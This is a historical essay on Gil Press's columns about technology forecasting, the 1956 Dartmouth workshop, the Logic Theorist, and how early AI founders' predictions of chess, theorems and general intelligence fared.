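# Gil Press on the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and the early predictions of machine intelligence

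## Who is Gil Press, and what does he say about the founders of AI?

The Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, known as the Dartmouth workshop, took place in Hanover, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had requested funding for it in a 1955 proposal that gave the field its name. Historians usually count them among the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), together with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were already working on a theorem-proving program called Logic Theorist. Several of these men expected thinking machines soon, or thought they already had them. In a 1957 talk, Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create," a remark that Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites as a sign of widespread over-optimism in the early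 days.

People who distrust current forecasts of machine intelligence often point back to those years. These forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people across most or all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the journalist Max Read, defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at any cognitive task. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Hanna and Bender in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's definition excludes work nobody pays for and requires systems to outperform people, while under the other definition matching them is enough, so a forecaster could be right by one definition and wrong by the other.

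An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a machine will arrive. The AI Futures Project has made a related estimate, that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, will start in 2027. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, discussed that estimate alongside the 1964 paper in which I. J. Good described the idea. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had specified a definition or a test.

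Gil Press worked in survey and market research before writing about the history of computing. According to his own short biography in the newsletter directory entry Reletter's *This Month In the History of Information Technologies*, he managed large survey projects at NORC, a social science research centre at the University of Chicago. He then did market analysis at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made minicomputers, and later worked in marketing and communications at EMC, which sold data storage. Foreign Policy's *Gil Press* adds that he is managing partner of gPress, a marketing, publishing and research consultancy. He later became a freelance writer, with a Forbes column called "Pressed Data", and he runs a free Substack newsletter on the history of information technologies that has passed 700 issues.

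Much of his historical writing traces how terms have been used. He compiled a history of data science for Ubiquity, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Press explained in *All posts by Gil Press* that it tracked the evolution of the term and the attempts to define it. A companion piece did something similar for "big data". He says on his blog's author page that he "launched the Big Data conversation".

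This account of Press's views draws on seven Forbes columns, one blog post on automation, and the description of his newsletter. The columns, which he reposted on his blog, run from December 2017 to *From Social Security to Social Anxiety* (2018). Together, these sources give his views on where AI came from and how companies sold it, and explain in detail why technology forecasts miss. None of them is about the Dartmouth workshop or its organisers, and none discusses AGI, so his opinion of the founders has to be inferred.

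### "Artificial intelligence" in quotation marks

*From Tabulating Machines to Machine Learning to Deep Learning*, Press's January 2018 column on the origins of today's AI, begins 67 years before the workshop. On 8 January 1889, Herman Hollerith received a patent for a machine that compiled statistics. Each punched card held one person's details, and the machine counted the cards by age, sex, occupation or any combination of such items. It counted 62,622,250 people for the 1890 census by the end of that year. The Census Bureau could finish its whole analysis within two years, compared with nearly ten for the smaller 1880 census. Press calls this the first large-scale machine learning project.

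Press then says that Hollerith's combination of statistics and computing machinery became known as "machine learning" in the late 1950s. It came back as "deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks, which the public knows as "artificial intelligence". Press puts the last term in quotation marks himself.

If this lineage is right, 1956 was not a great beginning, though Press does not say so or criticize the founders in the column. The lineage also has gaps. Hollerith's machine counted what clerks had punched but did not adjust itself in response to data, which is what "learning" means in machine learning. Logic Theorist searched for proofs, which is hardly statistics. Someone who took the column for a history of the whole field would miss the branch that Newell and Simon started, including some of the best-known forecasters.

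His newsletter's description also puts the term in quotation marks, promising episodes in the history of data, information, "modern computing ('artificial intelligence')" and the acquisition of knowledge. The description, as Reletter reproduces it, doesn't explain the quotation marks. The 2018 column comes closest to explaining them, and it suggests that Press treats the term as a popular label for work that already had a name. But the column applies the label to one technique, deep learning, while the newsletter applies it to modern computing in general.

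Press also writes about salesmanship. *How Steve Jobs and Thomas Watson Sr. Sold AI to the Public*, also from January 2018, describes IBM's unveiling of a room-sized calculator, the SSEC, on 27 January 1948. IBM's head, Thomas Watson Sr., had ordered his engineers to take the finished machine apart and rebuild it behind large windows in a ground-floor lobby on Madison Avenue, so that people on the pavement could watch the lights flash. He also wanted the lobby's black columns removed, but they held up the building, so IBM retouched them out of the brochure photograph instead.

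Press describes such machines as "endowed with artificial intelligence", or "giant brains" in the language of the day. He says Watson was the first to see that AI also stood for "augmented intelligence", because Watson presented the calculator as an aid to human thought. Watson cannot have thought of it that way, since nobody used the phrase "artificial intelligence" until 1955. The anachronism is Press's, and probably deliberate. It allows him to apply "AI" to any machine that a company presents to the public as thinking, and to treat the term's history as partly a history of marketing, which was his trade.

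Press often compares new excitement about technology with old. *Smart Machines Rising* (January 2018) opens with Time magazine naming the computer its "machine of the year" in January 1983. It later quotes a New York paper of 1839 that responded to the daguerreotype, the first practical form of photography, by telling engravers to drink their acid and die. It ends with a Wired writer's claim that the robots truly arrived in 2017. Press doesn't judge that claim, but he does conclude that automating a specialist's task opens it to other people. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, let managers without an accounting degree do their own management accounts. In a blog post, he quotes the journalist Kevin Maney, who asked in April 2017 whether the "AI tsunami" really differed from earlier upheavals. Press titled the post *The Challenge of Automation, 1965*, which hints that he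 thinks it didn't, but he doesn't argue the point.

### Why forecasts miss

Press writes at length about forecasting and includes himself among the forecasters he criticizes. *Inventing and Fumbling the Future* (January 2018) discusses a 1989 report by an IBM research team about a worldwide information utility. The team expected less need for travel agents, a flood of worthless information and more volatile politics. A 1993 AT&T film showed drivers paying tolls without stopping and people reading books on computers. All of this came true. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who had served on the IBM team, concluded that the future looks clear only in hindsight. Press disagrees, arguing that the forecasters saw the destination well enough, as others had years earlier, but were wrong about the road. He holds that "it matters a lot which road you are taking".

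Press finds three assumptions in the IBM and AT&T visions. Businesses would adopt the new utility first, and households last. The network would be costly to build and as dependable as the telephone system. Established companies would supply the information from central databases and charge for each use. Instead, the World Wide Web arrived. Tim Berners-Lee invented it in the same year as IBM's report, and it ran on the cheap, undependable Internet. IBM's researchers surely knew about the Internet, and they had even grasped the value of links between documents in separate databases. But the Internet fell short of what IBM's business customers required, and IBM did not control it. Press judges that both companies had extrapolated from their existing businesses to "what they wanted the future to be".

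Press had done the same at DEC. His 1989 report "Computing in the 1990s" forecast a distributed network of data centres, servers and desktop devices. Another report warned that users would face more data than they could sort, and he now presents this, with some irony, as a prediction of Google. None of these reports mentioned the Internet. DEC had what was then the largest private network in the world, with more than 10,000 electronic bulletin boards. Press had used the Internet only to answer occasional questions from readers at places like Argonne National Laboratory.

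The confession is persuasive about DEC, but Press's own examples weaken it as a general explanation. CompuServe and AOL were outside the established computer companies, yet they pursued the same vision of a paid, centralised service. Press says Apple's 1987 concept film, the Knowledge Navigator, was also an extrapolation from the company's business. It came closer to what followed because Apple's business was individuals and their information. So forecasters who extend their own position into the future may be right or wrong, depending a good deal on what that position is.

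The Apple film showed a university professor working with the help of a talking software agent. John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, told Press that the team had tried to map out what might seem obvious to everybody in twenty years. Thirty years later, in *The Knowledge Navigator* (December 2017), Press judged that Alexa, Siri and their rivals still fell far short of the agent's versatility and understanding. Sculley's new forecast, that such assistants would be indispensable by 2025, has aged well. In November 2026 jefftk described a morning spent reading Good's paper and discussing it with the AI model Claude, which also wrote the technical appendix. This is very nearly the scene in the film. Apple correctly predicted this kind of assistant but expected it well over a decade too early.

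Press explains errors of this kind by quoting two computer scientists. Peter Denning attributes unpredictability to chance events and to people's decisions about whether to adopt a technology, and says that neither more information nor more computing power can remove it. Bob Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, says that predicting the future is fairly easy, being precise is harder, and it is "hardest to get the timing right". Ethernet is an example of the timing problem. Its inventors received their patent in December 1977, but *Computer Networking* (December 2017) dates its large effect on office productivity to the mid-1990s. Human choice is also central to *From Social Security to Social Anxiety*, which argues that neither the telegraph nor the Internet is inherently democratising. Press argues there that American democracy depended on the values that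 citizens upheld, and he traces their networks of informed debate back to the Boston committee of correspondence of 1772.

### The argument in steps

Press does not turn these points on the founders of AI or on AGI in the columns. Someone who wanted to do so would have to add several steps:

1. Forecasters tend to extend into the future what they already have and what they want. (Press states this of IBM, AT&T and DEC.)
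2. A forecast can name the right destination and still miss the road, and the road shapes the outcome. (Stated.)
3. Adoption depends on events and decisions that nobody can calculate, so the date is the weakest part of a forecast. (Press quotes this from Denning and Metcalfe, with approval.)
4. What the public calls AI continues more than a century of statistical machinery. (Stated.)
5. The founders of AI forecast in the same manner, by extending the programs they had. (Inferred.)
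6. So do the people who now publish AGI timelines. (Inferred.)
7. AGI timelines therefore deserve little trust, least of all in their dates. (Inferred.)

The claim about the founders needs the most support. Press's examples are companies with networks and computers to sell, and researchers asking for a summer's funding have other reasons to be hopeful. The claim about statistical machinery adds little to his argument, since a technology can improve in small steps and still eventually match people at most tasks. That claim may explain why Press is skeptical of talk of a sudden break.

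Even if every step of Press's argument is granted, it differs from the usual track-record argument, which holds that present AGI forecasts deserve little trust because earlier ones failed. Press is interested in how forecasts go wrong, and most of his examples are predictions that came true by an unexpected route. They give a reason to doubt the date on an AGI timeline, but hardly any reason to think that AGI will never come. His examples also err in both directions. Apple's assistant arrived later than predicted, but the Web reached households far sooner than IBM, which had expected them to be the last to join the information utility, had predicted.

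At the end of *The Knowledge Navigator*, Press remarks that people keep seeking guideposts and visions, perhaps because so many predictions fail. He does not ask anyone to stop forecasting, and he cites the aim Denning and Metcalfe set for a book of essays they edited in 1997, which was to develop possibilities and list the choices ahead.

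## What happened at Dartmouth in 1956, and what had the organisers promised?

Press's columns do not cover the proposal that the founders of AI wrote before the workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a two-month study by ten people. The study would start from the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstract concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could solve at the time. They thought that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these aims in a summer of working together.

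The conjecture and the promise are different claims, though people often confuse them. The conjecture is about what is possible and sets no date, so even a century of failure would not refute it. The organisers' promise covered one summer's research, and progress on a single problem would be enough to keep it. The proposal does not forecast when machines would match people.

The organisers then listed seven aspects of the problem. The first was programming. They reasoned that if a machine can do a job, a computer can do it too by simulating that machine. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, rather than computers' limited speed or memory. Their other topics were language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction, creativity and the difficulty of calculations. They observed that a machine that can check answers to a problem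 can solve it by trying every possible answer. This is inefficient, and ruling it out requires a theory of efficiency. They guessed that creativity might be competent thinking plus some randomness guided by intuition.

Each organiser also wrote a separate, more cautious statement. Shannon wanted to begin with simple brain models in simple surroundings and work up in easy stages towards things like chess. McCarthy planned to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. Rochester wanted to build a machine that showed originality, either by copying the brain or by writing programs for problems that need original solutions. He thought either approach would probably work eventually, but did not know "how many years or generations it would take". When the proposal appeared in AI Magazine (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 2006), the editors left these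 statements out to save space.

One sentence in the statements includes a date. At the end of his own statement, Minsky wrote that he hoped to have, by summer 1956, "a model of such a machine fairly close to the stage of programming". By "such a machine" he meant one that learns an internal model of its surroundings and tries out solutions there before acting. Arriving with a design nearly ready to program was an ambitious goal in 1955, but it was far short of promising a mind. Hertog (2026), writing in the Dartmouth alumni magazine, wrongly attributes the sentence to McCarthy and offers it as evidence that McCarthy was bullish about building an intelligent machine.

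### Money and attendance

The organisers asked for $13,500, although the items in their budget add up to $13,000. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that his colleagues still found hard to grasp.

McCarthy later gave two explanations for the poor attendance. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short piece written from memory, he blamed the timing. The money came in December, when most of the people he wanted already had summer plans, and he thought 1957 would have been a better year. He also doubted that the group had spent the whole $7,500. But in a later interview, he complained that the foundation had given far too little. Money seems unlikely to have been the main constraint if some was left over, though a larger grant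 might have persuaded a few people to change their plans.

In late May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Six were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks, and Newell and Simon for the first two. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the summer from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August, but two of the six full-time people never came. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for all eight weeks, though More's attendance record for 16–20 July has just four people and Minsky isn't among them. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 attendees over the summer, but many came for a day or less, and a typical session had between three and eight people.

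The participants met on the top floor of the mathematics department, where one of them usually led a discussion of his own work. One afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary. On 23 July the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device that rewired itself until it became stable. Participants noted that it kept no memory of earlier solutions and that the time it needed rose exponentially with the number of units. Arthur Samuel of IBM talked about his checkers program. Ray Solomonoff presented a paper on a machine that would learn to predict from examples.

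On 7 August McCarthy tried to interest the group in a common project, perhaps a chess program for the IBM 704 computer, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down the reactions. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted people to work on geometry. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook but would go along with chess if nobody had a better idea. Shannon liked chess but doubted that it had much to do with artificial intelligence. No common project followed, so the group never met the condition attached to the organisers' promise, which was that people would work together.

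### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

The Logic Theorist was one of the few working ideas brought to Hanover. According to *Allen Newell*, a memoir published by the National Academies, Newell and Simon conceived it in December 1955. In January, when it existed on paper, Simon told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Simon's memory of its first run, one January evening. He and Newell copied the program's rules and the axioms of logic onto index cards and handed them out to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on one card when called on, and together they proved the theorems they had been set.

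The program dealt with propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if … then". It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking through the axioms and theorems in its memory for one that would give the statement once it had replaced the letters with suitable expressions. If it found none, it looked for a theorem that would give the statement on some further condition, and then tried to prove the condition. Theorem 2.45 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical basis of mathematics, is a small example:

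1. The goal is to prove that if "p or q" is false, then p is false.
2. The memory contains a general theorem: if A implies B, then the falsity of B implies the falsity of A.
3. With p in place of A and "p or q" in place of B, the second half of this theorem is the goal. The program therefore only has to prove the first half, that p implies "p or q".
4. The memory already contains that as a theorem, so the proof is complete.

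Each choice opens up others, so the possibilities branch like a tree, and most branches lead nowhere. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, explains that the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to cut off unpromising branches and keep the tree small. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw tried it on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. It proved 38, including theorem 2.45, which took 12 minutes. It ran out of time or memory in most of the 14 failures.

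The logician Hao Wang was unimpressed. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, he reported on a program he wrote for an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958. It proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, most of which went on reading in the problems and printing the proofs. The program removed the logical connectives one by one until only bare letters remained, then checked whether the same letter appeared on both sides, so it did not need rules of thumb. Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended heuristics by describing an automatic method that would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's program took about three seconds, and he answered that they had chosen a particularly inefficient method for their comparison.

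The two programs ran on different computers, so their times do not compare the methods exactly. But a faster computer would not have let the Logic Theorist prove all 14 theorems, because its makers knew of one it could never prove. They were also aiming for more than quick proofs. *The Logic Theory Machine*, their report for the RAND Corporation, describes heuristics similar to those that researchers had observed in people solving problems. Wang's result does not count against that broader aim, but it weakens the case for calling the program a thinking machine because of the theorems it proved, since his own program did better with a routine, step-by-step method.

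At Dartmouth, Newell claimed to have solved many of the problems the others were still considering. McCarthy remembered that only Newell, Simon and Shaw, and Samuel with his checkers program, had results from computer programs, while he and Minsky "had theories". The Logic Theorist's score of 38 out of 52 was not published until 1957, so the other participants probably judged the program more on its design than on its results. The program was an advance on a kind of problem that the organisers had listed, but Newell and Simon had done most of the work before the summer began.

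### Was this the founding of AI?

McCarthy conceded there had been "no real joint work". In *The Dartmouth Conference* he recalled that people who already worked on AI mostly kept to their own approaches, and people who worked mainly on other things did not take up AI. The group never wrote a report. Five participants returned in 2006 for a fiftieth-anniversary conference, where McCarthy again admitted that the collaboration had fallen short. Ray Solomonoff said he went in 1956 to convince everyone that machine learning was important, and came away knowing a lot about Turing machines, the mathematician's idealised computers.

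In an interview that same year, he said that McCarthy had expected them all to work together and "get something really going", and then burst out laughing. Hertog thinks he was laughing at the idea that AI could become real. That seems unlikely, because he predicted at the anniversary conference that really smart machines were not far off. He was more probably laughing at the idea of getting that group to work together. His notes from 1956 support this reading. He wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive", but thought the others might eventually invent a thinking machine by solving more and more interesting special problems.

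The summer changed a few people's work. McCarthy took the idea of list processing, a way of handling symbols in a computer's memory, from Newell, Shaw and Simon, and it led him to the programming language Lisp in 1958. Minsky's ideas about geometry led to a theorem prover that Herbert Gelernter built at IBM by 1959. Grace Solomonoff argues that Ray Solomonoff's paper turned Minsky from neural networks to symbols. She calls her account a "Ray's eye view", but Minsky confirmed this point himself.

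Accounts differ on whether the workshop founded a field. The historian Ronald Kline has called it "a piece of AI mythology". *Allen Newell* gives the Logic Theorist as the usual candidate for the birth of AI, and McCarthy thought that Newell and Simon had begun the first continuous work in 1954. *Conjoined Twins* describes AI as beginning as a brand that a few elite researchers used to win support, and that absorbed existing work on automata and neural networks. This is close to Press's interest in how companies sold thinking machines. Melanie Mitchell takes a more favourable view in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, accepting that the meeting produced no dramatic advances but crediting it with distinguishing AI from neighbouring fields.

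The workshop's best claim to importance is the name it gave the field. McCarthy and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers, and Shannon had wanted to keep its title, *Automata Studies*, modest. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he decided to "nail the flag to the mast" and call the subject artificial intelligence. He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody has found an earlier use. He also wanted to avoid the word "cybernetics" and Norbert Wiener, the assertive mathematician who led that field. *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, discusses an addendum to the proposal in which Newell and Simon were using the new name by March 1956. They still called their own work "complex information processing" for some years.

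The people who met in Hanover went on to dominate the field. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon were four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade. Between them they founded the leading American AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon. The workshop probably deserves little credit for this, since Newell and Simon were already established. But McCarthy thought it had made it easier to start the laboratory at MIT. When he and Minsky proposed one in the spring of 1958, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare".

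That reception is hard to reconcile with Hertog's statement that research funding dried up when the workshop failed to deliver. According to *Conjoined Twins*, it was only by the early 1970s that broken promises were making government and military funders reluctant to support some of the best-known projects. By then, AI researchers had promised much more than the progress proposed for the summer of 1956.

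## What did Simon, Newell and Minsky predict, and what came of it?

The bigger promises began on 14 November 1957, fifteen months after the workshop ended, when Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to management, and Simon told his audience that it had done more for the production clerk than for the vice-president. He said computers could now start on the vaguer problems that executives settle by judgement, and then made four forecasts for the next ten years. Simon had worked out the content of the talk with Allen Newell, and it appeared in print early the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

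Simon warned that working examples were "still very few". His list, quoted at length on the blog Conversable Economist, includes a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one that played a fair game of checkers, and the Logic Theorist, which found proofs. Simon openly based his forecast for the next decade on these programs and the speed of research, though Press never accuses the founders of forecasting this way. In 1958 Simon, Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence".

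The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the talk in the same journal. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, he sarcastically advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He also thought it irresponsible to call machines thinking or creative without explaining the words. Simon and Newell replied in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, they answered that they meant by these words "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". That makes it hard to excuse the talk as loose language. Simon had also said that machines would "in a visible future" handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is in effect a forecast of AGI, though it has no date.

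### Chess

The first forecast was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" by November 1967, provided that the rules let it compete.

Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had played poor but legal chess in its few recorded games. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus knew of no program that could play even amateur chess.

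IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. According to Scientific American, it was the first machine to defeat a reigning world champion in a six-game match. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* records that Simon conceded he had been off by a factor of four. The official title was not at stake, but Kasparov was widely recognised as the best human player. Sullivan (1997) made both points in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post that checked all four forecasts that October. Simon's proviso about the rules probably covers the objection about the title.

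Deep Blue beat Kasparov a year after losing to him, and grandmasters saw a clear change in how it played. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited better chess knowledge rather than speed. For example, the machine now gave a bishop a different value in different pawn formations. It examined 200 million positions a second, but that was only twice its speed the year before. Because it had to follow up four or five moves on average at each turn, looking one turn further ahead took four or five times the work. Doubling the speed therefore let it look at most half a turn further ahead.

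Simon correctly predicted that a computer could become chess champion, but he got the date wrong. Young AI researchers of the period believed that working out how to play great chess would mean getting to the core of human intellect, according to a history quoted by Coefficient Giving, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

### A new theorem

Simon's second forecast was that a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", also by November 1967.

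In the early 1960s the best evidence for it was a proof by Herbert Gelernter's program at IBM that an isosceles triangle has equal angles at its base. The proof needs no extra line because it compares the triangle with its mirror image. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the other angles must match too. W. Ross Ashby, who had described his homeostat at Dartmouth, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, in about AD 300. Gelernter had also predicted in 1960 that machines would be "proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence", and said that hardly any expert would deny it. Machines were not proving such theorems by 1963.

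A plausible candidate for fulfilling Simon's forecast came in 1996, when automated reasoning software at Argonne National Laboratory proved that a certain short set of axioms was enough to give Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether the axioms were enough, and good mathematicians had failed to settle the question for sixty years. Sullivan thought this proof was the closest match to the forecast but observed that the program had not discovered the theorem, which Robbins had already posed as a question.

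The second forecast came true 29 years late if a proof alone is enough. But Simon had said "discover and prove", and the Robbins proof does not count if both are required.

### Music and psychology

The third forecast, of "music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", was the smallest step from what already existed. In 1957 the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in what Simon believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and a competent judge had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting. But Simon didn't say which critics had to approve, or how many. Thirty years after the deadline, Sullivan could think of no music that met the forecast and asked the other subscribers for an example. Without an agreed test, it is hard to date the forecast's success, but nothing about it suggests that such music was impossible.

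Simon's fourth forecast was that within ten years "most theories in psychology" would become computer programs, or at least descriptions in words of what such programs are like.

Psychologists were slow to use computers to simulate thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the 1960s reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to Simon's ideas. The centre had a computer, but in 1965–66 staff spent 56 of the computer's 83 working hours a week on debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 nobody there had used it to simulate thinking. Even in Simon's own department, where he had research money for simulation from about 1961, most of the younger psychologists "did not become believers". Gigerenzer and Goldstein say psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers arrived in the late 1970s.

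Accepting that idea falls short of writing most theories as programs, and Sullivan thought psychology was too diverse for an easy verdict. Simon got the date wrong, but psychology did move at least partly in the direction he predicted. He agreed that psychologists were held back because computers were scarce and unfamiliar, which fits Peter Denning's point about adoption.

Simon stood by his forecasts. In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him by email where the chess forecast had appeared. In the exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon gave the reference and added that he regarded the forecasts as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. His judgment is fair about what machines would eventually do, but he had put "within ten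 years" in all four forecasts, and a computer did not become chess champion until thirty years after the 1967 deadline.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast, made a little later, was that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous list of failed forecasts, dates it to 1965 and so sets the deadline at 1985. But Coefficient Giving, which quotes the surrounding passage, dates it to 1960.

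The earlier date is almost certainly right. Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) has 50 pages and his *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) has 111, but they appear in the online reading list *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* as one work under different titles. The simplest explanation is that Simon reused the earlier text in the longer book and left "within twenty years" unchanged. In that case, the original deadline was 1980, though someone reading the sentence in 1965 would naturally have taken it to mean 1985.

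Simon wrote the sentence while discussing which jobs people would keep. He thought they would keep those in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those in which machines were least superior. He expected these to include some rough manual work, operating some machinery such as earth-movers, some unusual problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Coefficient Giving therefore doubts that he was predicting anything like human-level AI.

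That reading seems too generous. Suppose a machine is ten times as fast as a person at accounts and twice as fast at digging. While machines are scarce, it is more efficient to use them for the accounts and leave people to dig. Comparative advantage can therefore preserve human jobs even if machines can do every one of them. Simon separated the two questions himself. He said that "technologically" machines would be capable of any work, while "economically" people would keep some of it. The context softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about machines. His optimism about workers fits this too. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) found in the 1965 book an argument that new technology will not lower every worker's wages, and should raise average wages if capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods.

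Machines did not meet either deadline. In 1997, Simon and Munakata wrote that computers were "still far behind people in performing in complex everyday environments".

Simon wrote "any work", so his forecast remains unfulfilled as long as there is one job machines cannot do. He was wrong about the date, but that does not settle whether such machines are possible.

### Minsky's three dates

Marvin Minsky's forecasts became bolder over the 1960s, if all those attributed to him are his. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He died in 2016 without seeing this happen. His use of "may" means the forecast cannot strictly be wrong, though he was plainly optimistic. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) quotes him, also from 1961, on an approaching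 era that problem-solving machines would strongly influence and quite possibly dominate.

Minsky dropped the hedge in his 1967 textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. In about 1997, he told an interviewer that the field had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and had not got far towards a truly intelligent machine. He was wrong about the date, though such a machine may still prove possible.

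The most extravagant forecast appeared in Life magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and within months it would teach itself to genius level. No such machine had appeared by 1978, the end of that period.

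Minsky denied having said it. Two histories of AI that Coefficient Giving consulted report that he wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, complained that Darrach described watching it roll down the hall. Raphael said his team had been changing computers throughout the visit and had shown Darrach nothing. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

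The article gives another reason for doubt. Minsky and Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. Minsky would have been rash to promise a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978 when nursery rhymes were still this difficult.

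Other evidence is less helpful to Minsky. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that when he was about to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to exploit Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks, saying "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". So Minsky may have said something of the kind without meaning it. He may also have misremembered how cautious he was. In a recorded interview, he recalled telling the director Stanley Kubrick that computers in 2001 would speak nicely but probably not "understand what they're saying very well". This prediction was accurate, but he must have made it before Kubrick's film came out in 1968, and it is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1967.

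Nobody seems to have found a copy of the rebuttal, so the quotation is best treated as disputed. Boys Who Cried AI prints it without mentioning the denial. Darrach also wrote that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among Minsky's colleagues, and that they all agreed such a machine would come. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found more cautious views. Of those surveyed, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

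### McCarthy and Shannon

John McCarthy appears to have left no early forecast with a date. The closest thing to one is a goal, reported second-hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Coefficient Giving nevertheless guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like Simon's and Minsky's.

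In 1977, after the disappointments, McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years".

Lists of the founders' failed predictions usually leave out Claude Shannon, who made forecasts with time frames that turned out well. In 1961 he thought it almost certain that within a decade engineers would shrink circuits about as much as the transistor had shrunk the early vacuum-tube computers, and integrated circuits soon did that. Two years later he expected no spectacular results from artificial neural networks for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought the problem of machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

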